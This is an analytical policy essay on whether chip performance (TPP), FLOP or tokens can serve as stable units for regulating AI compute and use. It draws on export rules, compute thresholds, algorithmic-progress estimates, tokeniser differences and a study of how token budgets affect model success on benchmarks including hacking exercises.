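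The bureau's reason for the level is that this much computing power can be used to train or run advanced models, which could help with weapons development and cyber-espionage. That reason would justify many other levels equally well. In January 2025 the same bureau created an exemption for what it called low processing performance, which Faegre Drinker (2025) put at up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips per recipient per year. That is more than twice the amount that counts as significant now. The two figures are consistent because the 2025 exemption was never open to Chinese companies, but they show that the threshold depends mostly on how far the government trusts the customer.

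Several data centres count as one if they are "linked", meaning operators have networked them to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. This improves on the older computer rules, which left out clusters on ordinary networks.

Companies have until January 19, 2027 to send the bureau comments, so most objections so far come from their lawyers. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as points to contest, and suggests that operators consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. The firm also disputes the bureau's position on the legality of past rentals. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, according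 to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

The same rule abolished the export classification for model weights, the parameters needed to run a model. The Bureau of Industry and Security created the classification in January 2025, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, to cover unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The government never enforced it. The remaining rules control hardware by its speed, rather than models by the total computation used to train them.

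### What the threshold allows in a year

The rule limits how much computing power a customer can access at any moment, but not how long the customer may use it. A company that rents 700 H100s all year stays below the threshold, while one that rents 7,000 for a single day goes far above it, even though it gets less than a thirtieth of the chip time.

Dividing 12,000,000 by 16 gives 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so chips running constantly at their peak would perform 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, which is typical of a well-run training job, the total is about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year.

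This figure depends heavily on the assumptions. For the same 12,000,000 TPP, the total would be 2.4 × 10²⁴ if the chips ran at 10% of their peak and 3.8 × 10²⁵ if they used 8-bit numbers at 80% of peak, a 16-fold difference.

For training, the threshold is fairly strict. The largest training runs use about 10²⁷ FLOP, and a company at the limit would need about a century to complete one at 40% utilisation. But it could train a smaller model. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, not counting earlier experiments. That would take about five months on 758 such chips.

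The threshold is much looser for running a model that already exists. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that a question and answer takes 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so even at 10% utilisation the chips could handle about 3 billion exchanges a year. How much hacking that would amount to depends on the model. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese AI companies may move training to China and run their models overseas. The threshold leaves them plenty of room to do so.

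A regulator could make TPP into a measure of use by multiplying it by time, as an electricity meter turns kilowatts into kilowatt-hours. Renting 758 H100s for a year would be about 105 billion TPP-hours. Cloud companies' bills already record the chip-hours. TPP-hours would treat the 700 chips and the 7,000 chips properly, but would still count an idle chip the same as a busy one.

### How well TPP works as a unit

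The main weakness of TPP is that the same amount can be far more useful to a user in some cases than in others, even with the same model. Memory speed makes a large difference, because a chip writing an answer for a single user has to read nearly all of the model's parameters from memory for each token. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, an H100 can read them at most 48 times per second and an H20 57 times. The H20 can therefore be slightly faster, with less than a sixth of the TPP. The H100 is faster when it serves many users at once, because it can then use each parameter several times after reading it.

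The Bureau of Industry and Security has dealt with memory through separate rules. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) introduced controls on sales of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips use. The remote-access rule does not cover that memory, and it applies only to processors above the 2023 TPP and density limits. The H20 is just below those limits, so a data centre that rented out only H20s might not need a licence.

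TPP also doesn't count the network between the chips. A thousand H100s have the same total TPP whether or not fast links connect them. Those links matter a great deal for training, but much less for running hundreds of copies of a hacking model, because each copy can work on its own target.

Adjusting for bit length works only if a chip's speed doubles each time the numbers get half as long. On Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, speed triples from about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second to 15,000 trillion 4-bit ones, so its TPP is 40,000 at 8 bits and 60,000 at 4. The rules use the higher figure, even for a customer whose model becomes too inaccurate at 4 bits. CTP overstated the performance of desktop chips in a similar way. The error for Blackwell Ultra is a factor of 1.5, which is probably small enough for a quota.

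The software running on the chips matters far more. A data centre's TPP is the same whether it runs GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, despite the gap between them at Zero Energy. The remote-access rule partly reflects this by exempting commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see on shopping sites and social media, because they "do not pose the same national security threat." But to apply the exemption, a supplier has to find out what the customer is doing with the chips, which can't be determined from TPP.

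TPP adds up better than CTP because it is a plain sum, without CTP's coupling factors. The total therefore doesn't depend on what counts as a processor or how a manufacturer divides processors among chips. However, TPP is summed only within a group of linked data centres, so a company could apparently rent 700 H100s at each of ten unlinked sites without any site passing the threshold. Although ten separate sites are poorly suited to training one model, they work well for running many copies of a model.

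It is also easy to count. Anyone can calculate a chip's TPP from its published specifications, and a data-centre operator knows how many chips each customer rents. Finding out who ultimately owns the customer is harder, but any unit would have that problem.

Chip designers have repeatedly reduced what the rules count while keeping much of what customers wanted. They slowed the links when the rules counted link speed, and cut TPP but improved the memory when the rules counted TPP. Customers can also use better software to get more work out of the same 758 chips. Counting the operations the chips actually perform would account for idle time, but it would still miss these gains from software.

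## Is FLOP a stable measure of use?

A few laws already count total FLOP rather than chip speed, but only the FLOP that developers spend on training.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must then test what the model can do, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it when he took office. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that at the end of 2024 about 20 models were above the European threshold and no known model was above the American one. California's governor vetoed a bill with a 10²⁶ threshold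 in September 2024, then signed a narrower law with the same threshold, SB 53, a year later.

Lawmakers chose training FLOP because a model's error rate falls fairly smoothly as its developer uses more compute to train it, a pattern known as a scaling law. Particular abilities are less closely tied to compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions could hardly add or multiply until the ability appeared rather suddenly at about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

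Researchers have spent years estimating how much more a FLOP of training achieves each year. These estimates do not measure use, but they are a good place to start because a FLOP limit on use would face the same kind of change.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress in training comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The study compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports its finding that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 3 each year.

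Later estimates are mostly higher. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3× to 60× a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2× and 50×, and the caveat that this guess might change from day to day.

One way to estimate how quickly the training compute needed for a capability falls is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fit a line to their compute over time. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), does this for several levels, using models from 2023 to 2025. A weighted average of the slopes gives a fall of about 60× a year, and the median slope gives 16×.

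These lines often rest on very few models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* includes one level at which six models, released over about seven months, imply that the compute needed falls 30,000× a year. At the next level up, two models released five weeks apart imply a fall of only 2× a year, though that line had no weight in the average. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that happened every month, compute needs would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

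The other approach is to assume an equation that connects compute and capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined scores from 38 tests to put 179 models on one capability scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training FLOP, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. The number k describes how much capability rises with extra compute. To find it, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

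The result depends heavily on k. Meta's LLaMA 2 models alone give 4× a year, while its LLaMA 3.1 models give 20×. Ho and colleagues put the range at 1× to 50× when they include statistical uncertainty.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's figure describes how quickly other developers can reach a level that someone has already reached. These followers have an advantage because they can use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Estimates usually leave out the compute that went into the large model, so distillation looks like an enormous gain in efficiency.

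Gains from better data can also be mistaken for gains from better algorithms. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress at 10× a year would make the later model about a million times as efficient. Their designs do not seem different enough to explain that, and better training data probably accounts for much of it. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* held data and model size fixed and found a gain of only about 1.6× a year. It makes little difference to a regulator whether the savings come from algorithms or data, but it does matter that nobody can say which will continue.

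The measured improvement from algorithms also depends on the choice of test. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses a 2020 study of image recognition, which found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012. Algorithms seem to matter less if the target is easier, because early models could reach it with slightly more compute. If the target is so hard that early models might never have reached it, almost all of the improvement seems to come from algorithms.

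A more basic problem is that the gain from a new algorithm can depend on how much compute its user has. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models using the LSTM, a design common before 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better level.

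Extending these trends to the training budgets of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360× since 2012, or 2.1× a year. On a logarithmic scale, the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data together accounted for 88% of that gain. Both changes help large developers far more than small ones. For someone training with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the same period might be just 20×.

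This is a long extrapolation, from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to training runs more than ten thousand times larger, but the conclusion has some independent support. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review and some small tests by a University of Chicago team, which also found that the largest algorithmic advances had needed a lot of compute.

### What progress does to a fixed number

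At 3× a year, a fixed FLOP allowance buys in five years what once took 243 times as much. Other rates give very different results:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Gain after 1 year | Gain after 3 years | Gain after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1× | 2.1 | 9 | 41 |
| 3× | 3 | 27 | 243 |
| 10× | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 60× | 60 | 216,000 | 778 million |

At 40% utilisation, about 800 H100 chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, in a year. If the compute needed to match a model trained at that threshold falls 3× a year, then after five years a developer would need about 4 × 10²² FLOP, which three or four chips could perform in a year. If it falls 60× a year, a single H100 could do it in about half a minute, which is hard to believe. The highest estimates probably describe the first year or two after a capability appears, when followers have the most to copy. Gundlach and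 colleagues also give a reason to doubt that savings continue at the same pace down to very small amounts of compute.

Even the slowest rate in the table exceeds a factor of two within a year, which would be a problem for a quota. The export limits for computers had to double at about the same pace, every eight to eleven months. Scheduled cuts to the quota could keep up with a steady rate, but this rate is very uncertain.

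### Should a threshold fall or rise?

Barnett argues that a training threshold must be lowered if algorithmic progress lets developers make a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold. He adds that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if the compute required fell far enough, for example to what one consumer graphics card can provide.

Regulators also face pressure to raise any fixed threshold, because more and more models exceed it. In April 2025 there were about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. It assumes that the compute available for AI will grow about fourfold a year, and that developers will keep dividing training compute between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. The real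 count could be higher because the data cover only notable models. However, some models above the thresholds would fall outside European law because their developers don't offer them in Europe.

A regulator with a fixed staff cannot examine ten times as many models with the same care. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, and the law allows the European Commission to change the threshold.

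A FLOP threshold that tracks a fixed level of capability would quickly diverge from one that tracks the largest training runs. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, the regulator would have to cut the first threshold to a third every year. The second would have to be multiplied by five, because the largest training runs are growing 5× a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If the two thresholds started at the same number, they would differ by a factor of 15 after one year and 225 after two.

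Kumar and Manning also consider a moving threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But a model could fall below the threshold just because another company had trained a bigger one, while remaining just as dangerous. The proposal to tie export limits to the Top 500 list of computers had the same weakness.

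Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule targets a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall, because the ability is just as dangerous when it takes less compute. If the rule is meant to catch unforeseen abilities in the newest models, the threshold can rise as those models use more compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives some support to this second aim, suggesting that careful developers at the frontier may give everyone else time to prepare defences before the same capabilities spread. This benefit depends on someone using that time to prepare the defences.

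### Counting the FLOP spent on use

A yearly allowance for inference FLOP would face the same conflict. As ordinary use grew, more firms would reach the limit and ask for a higher one, while each FLOP would accomplish more than before.

The number of FLOP in a given use of a language model is fairly easy to estimate. As a rule of thumb, the model performs about two FLOP per token for each active parameter, one to multiply and one to add. Active parameters are those used to process a given token, and in the many recent models with a mixture-of-experts design, they are only some of the total. The estimate leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which becomes significant in very long texts.

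Suppose two customers each have an allowance of 10²¹ FLOP a year, about what one H100 performs in a month at 40% utilisation. They use it on the same kind of hacking task with two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 500 billion | 500 billion |
| Active parameters | 500 billion | 50 billion |
| FLOP per token | 10¹² | 10¹¹ |
| Tokens the allowance pays for | 1 billion | 10 billion |
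| Tokens per attempt | 2 million | 1 million |
| Attempts | 500 | 10,000 |
| Success rate | 50% | 80% |
| Tasks completed | 250 | 8,000 |

The customer with Model B completes 32 times as many tasks. A factor of 10 comes from the lower compute per token, a factor of 2 from the shorter attempts and a factor of 1.6 from the higher success rate. The regulator could correct for the first factor by looking up the number of active parameters, if the developer disclosed it. The other two depend on the task, and somebody would have to run tests to measure them. A third model with 5 billion active parameters would get 100 billion tokens from the same allowance, and might complete no tasks.

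Developers can widen such gaps by using more compute for training. Tadepalli cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut the inference compute for the same work to about a tenth. A limit on inference FLOP would not cover the extra training, which the developer does only once, and every customer could do about ten times as much work within the same limit.

There are fewer estimates of progress in inference than in training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of test performance has been falling 5× to 10× a year, partly because of better hardware and competition. Tadepalli reports that, on a test of graduate-level science questions, better algorithms alone lower the price about 3.2× a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5× to 6.8×. This estimate is rough because it comes from the prices of a few openly available models over a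 short period. If algorithms for hacking improved at the same rate, the same FLOP allowance would be enough for about 350 times as much hacking after five years.

### Would effective compute repair the unit?

Researchers often adjust for algorithmic progress by using effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. If algorithms have become ten times as efficient since 2024, then 10²¹ FLOP today count as 10²² effective FLOP. A regulator could set the allowance in 2024-equivalent FLOP and leave it unchanged.

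California's legislators tried something similar in a May 2024 draft of the vetoed bill, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos. The draft also covered any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. The final version replaced that wording with a plain count of operations and a minimum cost.

One difficulty is choosing the multiplier. Epoch AI's interval for the rate of progress runs from 2× to 50× a year, so the multiplier after two years could be anything from 4 to 2,500. Researchers can combine several estimates, but the result depends on how they weight them. Tadepalli took four estimates, ranging from 1.1× to 3.2× a year, gave half the weight to the one based on inference prices and split the rest equally among the other three, which gives about 2.5× a year. That is a sensible compromise for a forecast, but a company whose allowance depended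 on those weights would have good reason to contest them.

More data would narrow that range, but would not settle what to compare new models with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but they are always exactly twice as efficient as Transformers that use all their parameters for every token. After five years, a regulator who had chosen LSTMs as the reference would have cut the FLOP allowance by a factor of more than eleven, while one who had chosen those Transformers would not have changed it, even though both had measured the same models correctly.

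A multiplier based on the date also doesn't correct for differences between models in use at the same time. In the example, Models A and B would get the same multiplier if both were in use in 2026, and the customer with Model B would still complete 32 times as many tasks. Correcting for this difference would require a conversion factor for each model, and probably for each kind of task. Finding those factors would require testing how much work every model does per FLOP, so the measurement would depend mostly on those tests.

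Measuring use in effective compute also requires assuming that enough weak AI equals a smaller amount of strong AI. Tadepalli rejects this assumption for AI research as a whole, because it implies that some number of first-year computer-science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He accepts it within a single task, where a very good model can replace an adequate, less expensive one. The assumption seems doubtful even within a single task when the task is among the hardest in hacking. Enough runs of GPT-5.6 Sol would equal one run of GPT-6 Astra in effective compute, though Sol never broke into Zero Energy.

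### Compute as a first filter

Computer scientist Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds in a 2024 paper. In a passage that Pistillo and Villalobos quote, she objected that many large improvements in performance are "completely ignored by compute thresholds since they don't contribute to training FLOP."

Later developments have strengthened her argument. When the EU drafted its law, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, used 90% to 99% of all training compute, according to a 2025 article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff. Developers have since added other stages that improve models much more per FLOP. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's original compute. Part of the gain came from letting o1 reason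 for longer when it answered. Tools such as web search and coding software can also make a model more capable without further training.

Defenders of thresholds accept most of this. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Matteo Pistillo and several colleagues, recommends using training compute to pick out models for closer examination, and updating the threshold as technology changes. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler also defended thresholds as a first filter in a 2024 paper. Developers can estimate training compute, unlike test results, before they start training, and the cost of very large training runs keeps small companies and universities below the threshold. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time on tests. The Epoch AI article takes a similar view, arguing that new capabilities will probably keep appearing first in the models with the most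 compute.

The two sides therefore disagree less about how well FLOP predict danger than about how often a dangerous model will fall below the threshold. Hooker's objection is strongest for the later models that MIRI studied, which reach the previous year's dangerous level with a small fraction of the compute. The threshold still works reasonably well for the first model to reach a new level, as long as that model is also one of the largest.

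This defence does not easily extend to measuring use, because the heaviest users of AI are not usually the most dangerous. A large chatbot company may use 10²⁷ FLOP a year, mostly to answer harmless questions, while a typical break-in at Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. A regulator who ranked customers by FLOP would start with the chatbot company and might never investigate the hacker.

The ranking would be more useful among the approved customers of a single restricted model. Each token would require about the same number of FLOP for every customer, and a firm that used a hundred times as many FLOP as its competitors would be worth inspecting. A duty to report heavy use could work even if the FLOP estimates were off by a factor of five. But at 3× a year, algorithmic progress alone would exceed that margin in about 18 months, so the regulator would have to reset the reporting threshold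 each time the developer released a new version.

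## Is the token a stable measure of use?

Tokens are easier to count than FLOP, because AI companies already bill by the token and counting them doesn't require knowing how many parameters the model has. China's three mobile operators sell monthly token bundles that resemble mobile data plans, according to *Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for metering AI as a public utility. A limit on dangerous use could work like one of these bundles if a token were worth about the same on every model.

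### How text becomes tokens

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) describes how developers make this list. In one common method, byte-pair encoding, a program starts with single characters as tokens, finds the two tokens that most often occur side by side in a large sample of text, and adds the pair to the vocabulary as a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary is as large as the developer wants. For example, "t" and "h" might merge into "th", which might later merge with "e" into "the". Common words usually end up as one token and rare words as several.

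Developers build their tokenisers from different samples of text and choose different vocabulary sizes, so the number of tokens in the same text varies between models. The word "antidisestablishmentarianism" is four tokens for a model called Fuyu, five for Grok, six for GPT-5 and nine for the early Llama models. Roberts and colleagues also compared ten tokenisers on eight kinds of text. Token counts differed by 20% to 50% on most kinds, including essays and computer code, and by a factor of two on emojis and long strings of digits.

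Token counts differ more between tokenisers in some languages than in others. Aun and colleagues ran the same 1,012 sentences in 18 languages through 16 tokenisers. The highest count was 1.22 times the lowest for English, but more than five times the lowest for Tamil and Khmer. On a Llama 3 model, someone writing in Tamil would use up a token allowance almost eight times as fast as someone writing the same thing in English. These differences should matter less for hacking, which mostly involves code and commands. In each of the 24 programming languages tested, the highest count was at most 1.21 times the lowest.

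A developer can also change the tokeniser between versions. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.7 would turn the same input into 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as Opus 4.6. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, Willison (2026) thought this was the first time a new Claude model had changed the tokeniser. A firm with a fixed token allowance could have found that it covered up to about a quarter less input after upgrading. Legal limits on tokens would give developers a reason to make the opposite change, since a larger tokeniser vocabulary generally lowers the token count without changing what the model can do.

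Even a single model can split the same text into tokens in more than one way. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) describes sending models the same prompt 100 times, and gives an example of two identical answers, one of which cost 7.7% more because it contained more tokens.

A regulator could fix most of this by counting characters, or by running everyone's text through one reference tokeniser. Either method would require access to the text, including the parts that customers never see. Without that access, the regulator would need a correction for each tokeniser, and some tokenisers are secret. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) measured the one in Anthropic's newer models by sending 7,991 requests to the company's token-counting service, sentence by sentence. The paper's first draft was off by one token per sentence. Working out these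 corrections is tedious but not difficult, and for code the remaining error would be well within a factor of two.

### Which tokens to count

The model processes input tokens, the text that a user sends, all at once and generates output tokens one at a time. Both take similar FLOP per token, but output is slower because it requires repeated reads from memory, and companies charge more for it.

Many models also write reasoning tokens, in which they work through a problem before answering. These take as much computing as other output tokens. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, customers cannot see them through the company's programming interface but pay for them as output, and a response may include from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them.

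Cached tokens are input that the model processed in an earlier request. The company stores the intermediate results so that the chips don't have to repeat the work. Storing them is especially useful for agents, models that carry out a long series of actions, because the software normally sends the whole conversation again at every step. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes how each new request reads the earlier content from the cache.

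Suppose a security firm is using GPT-6 Astra to test a network. The table shows one invented request from partway through the job, at the standard prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models*. It leaves out the small surcharge for storing new text in the cache.

| Kind of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input (the conversation so far) | 60,000 | $1 | $0.060 |
| New input (the result of the last command) | 2,000 | $10 | $0.020 |
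| Reasoning | 4,000 | $50 | $0.200 |
| Visible answer (the next command) | 500 | $50 | $0.025 |
| Total | 66,500 | | $0.305 |

This request used 500 tokens if the regulator counts only the visible answer, 4,500 with reasoning, 6,500 with new input as well, and 66,500 with cached text included. The largest figure is 133 times the smallest. OpenAI and Anthropic also define "input tokens" differently. An answer in the developer-forum thread *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted* explains that OpenAI's figure includes cached text, so it would be 62,000 for this request. Anthropic reports cached text separately, so its figure would be 2,000.

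Cached tokens distort the count further as a job gets longer. If each of n steps adds a tokens to the conversation, the software resends

a × n(n − 1)/2

tokens of old text in total. With 1,000 tokens per step, a job of 100 steps adds 100,000 tokens of new text and resends 4.95 million. Two jobs of 50 steps add the same amount of new text but resend only 2.45 million. A limit on total tokens would therefore count the long job about twice as heavily as the two short ones, simply because of how the software handles conversations.

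Leaving out cached tokens would solve that problem, but they do take some computing, because the chips have to read the stored results for every token they write. Aun and colleagues calculated that, for a small Llama model writing a 420-token answer, a cached token takes 64% as much chip time as a new one, and their measurements gave 58%. Companies charge proportionally far less for cached tokens. An output token costs 50 times as much as a cached one on GPT-6 Astra and 200 times as much on Anthropic's newest public model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A regulator who weighted tokens by price would get a different unit for each company.

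Weighting them by computing cost runs into another problem. Requests that the chips serve together share each reading of the parameters, so the cost of a token depends on what other customers are doing. The amount of memory the chips read per output token is

W/n + K

where W is the size of the parameters, n is the number of requests and K is the size of the stored results for one request. If W is 8 gigabytes and K is 0.25, a request served alone takes 8.25 gigabytes per token, while one served with 31 others takes 0.5. On one of their own chips, Aun and colleagues calculated that the cost per token fell by a factor of 22.5 between one request and 70.

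A proof shows that no meter can add up across requests, ignore other customers' traffic and exactly match the cost of serving requests. Ten identical requests cost less when the chips serve them together than one after another, but a meter that adds up and ignores other traffic has to give the same total both times.

This result is a bigger problem for a company setting prices than for a regulator. The danger of a working attack doesn't depend on how many other users shared the chip, so a regulator's unit doesn't have to match the cost. The common unit that Aun and colleagues propose doesn't match it either, since it charges every request as if the chips were serving 32 at once. In a simulation with five customers and four models, counting plain tokens overcharged some customers relative to others by as much as 7.4 times, and the new unit reduced this to 2.4 times. But the unit deliberately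 leaves out the quality of the answers, and buyers and sellers agree separately on which models are good enough for a request. A regulator measuring dangerous use would want the unit to capture the difference between models above all.

### What a larger token budget achieves

The best evidence on this comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AI Security Institute study of how models' success depends on their token budget, the most tokens a model may use in one attempt at a task. The study covers 12 models that OpenAI and Anthropic released or shared with testers between April 2025 and April 2026. The researchers tested six of them on five tests in programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. For hacking, they reused earlier results from ten models on 71 exercises and from five models on a simulated company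 network.

The token budgets, which counted input, output and reasoning, ranged from 5 million per attempt for exam questions to 50 million for the hacking exercises and 100 million for the network. When a conversation got too long, the software replaced the older part with a summary and let the model continue. Models could submit an answer, revise it and submit again, up to 999 times, although the software ended most attempts in which a model kept giving the same answer.

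In the five main tests, each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five times without feedback. In the hacking tests, it made five attempts and was told only whether it had succeeded.

The researchers compared success at the budgets that other evaluators typically use with success at their own, larger budgets:

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
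|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Gains on the two programming tests were small partly because their typical budgets were already large. The HealthBench result is more striking, since a budget 625 times as large made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

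On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the models received feedback on whether their answers were right and 8.3 points without it. The 8.3-point figure is probably still too high, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later changed its answer. Hackers often get this kind of feedback from the target, for example when they try a stolen password.

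In the hacking exercises, a model has to break into a system or crack a code to find a hidden piece of text. All ten models were still improving with a budget of 50 million tokens, where improving means gaining at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in budget. Nobody knows how many of the exercises they could solve with a larger budget. A regulator who tested a model with a million tokens per attempt would underestimate what a customer with a large allowance could do with it.

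### How newer models improved

The researchers split the improvement between older and newer models into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model can solve, meaning it succeeds in at least two attempts. Efficiency is how many output tokens it needs for a solution, and reliability is how often it succeeds. They measured efficiency and reliability only on tasks within a model's reach.

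Their regressions imply the following changes between the oldest and newest models on each test, for a task of average difficulty:

| Test | Reach (percentage points) | Output tokens per solution | Reliability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises | +49 | −75% | +22 |
| FrontierMath | +63 | no clear change | +61 |
| TerminalBench | +25 | −33% | +15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | no clear change | +22 |
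| HealthBench | +10 | −49% | no clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | −19% | +10 |

Reach improved on all six tests, reliability on five, and efficiency on four. Hacking is unusual because all three improved a lot. The efficiency comparison is not quite fair, because newer models also solve harder tasks, which may take more tokens. On the 27 hacking exercises that all ten models could solve, the newest model needed about 60% fewer tokens than the oldest, which was released a year earlier.

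If only efficiency had changed, a regulator could correct the token count with one factor per model. Each token on the newest model would count as 2.5 tokens on the oldest, so an allowance of 100 million tokens would become 40 million on the newest model. Customers of either model could then find about the same number of solutions on those 27 exercises. The regulator could also correct for reliability, at least for one kind of task. If a model succeeded in half of its attempts instead of a quarter, each of its tokens would count as two.

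No such correction works for reach. With 40 million tokens, the newest model could still solve exercises that the oldest had failed in every attempt. The regulator could count each of the newest model's tokens as 1,000, which would leave an allowance of 100,000. That might be too few for the hardest exercises, but the customer could then do only a four-hundredth as much ordinary work as a customer with the old model. Any single multiplier would be far too strict for the easy exercises or far too lax for the hard ones.

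The older models failed those exercises within 50 million tokens, but they were still improving, so a larger budget would probably have led to some more successes. For the exercises they would then have solved, a conversion factor does exist, but it may be very large and would differ from the factor for easy exercises. On the simulated network, the oldest of the five models stopped improving before it reached the 100-million-token limit, which suggests that more tokens alone would not prevent some failures.

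The right factor also depends on the size of the allowance. In the hacking exercises, newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens, so the gap between old and new models widened as the budget grew. A factor that the regulator measured at one million tokens would probably be too small at 50 million.

### Do tokens add up?

Although token counts can be added together, the results obtained with those tokens can't. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that split the same number of tokens equally. The ten short attempts counted as a success if any one of them found the answer.

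| Test | Total tokens | Success, one long attempt | Success, ten short attempts | Total above which ten short attempts do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
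| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

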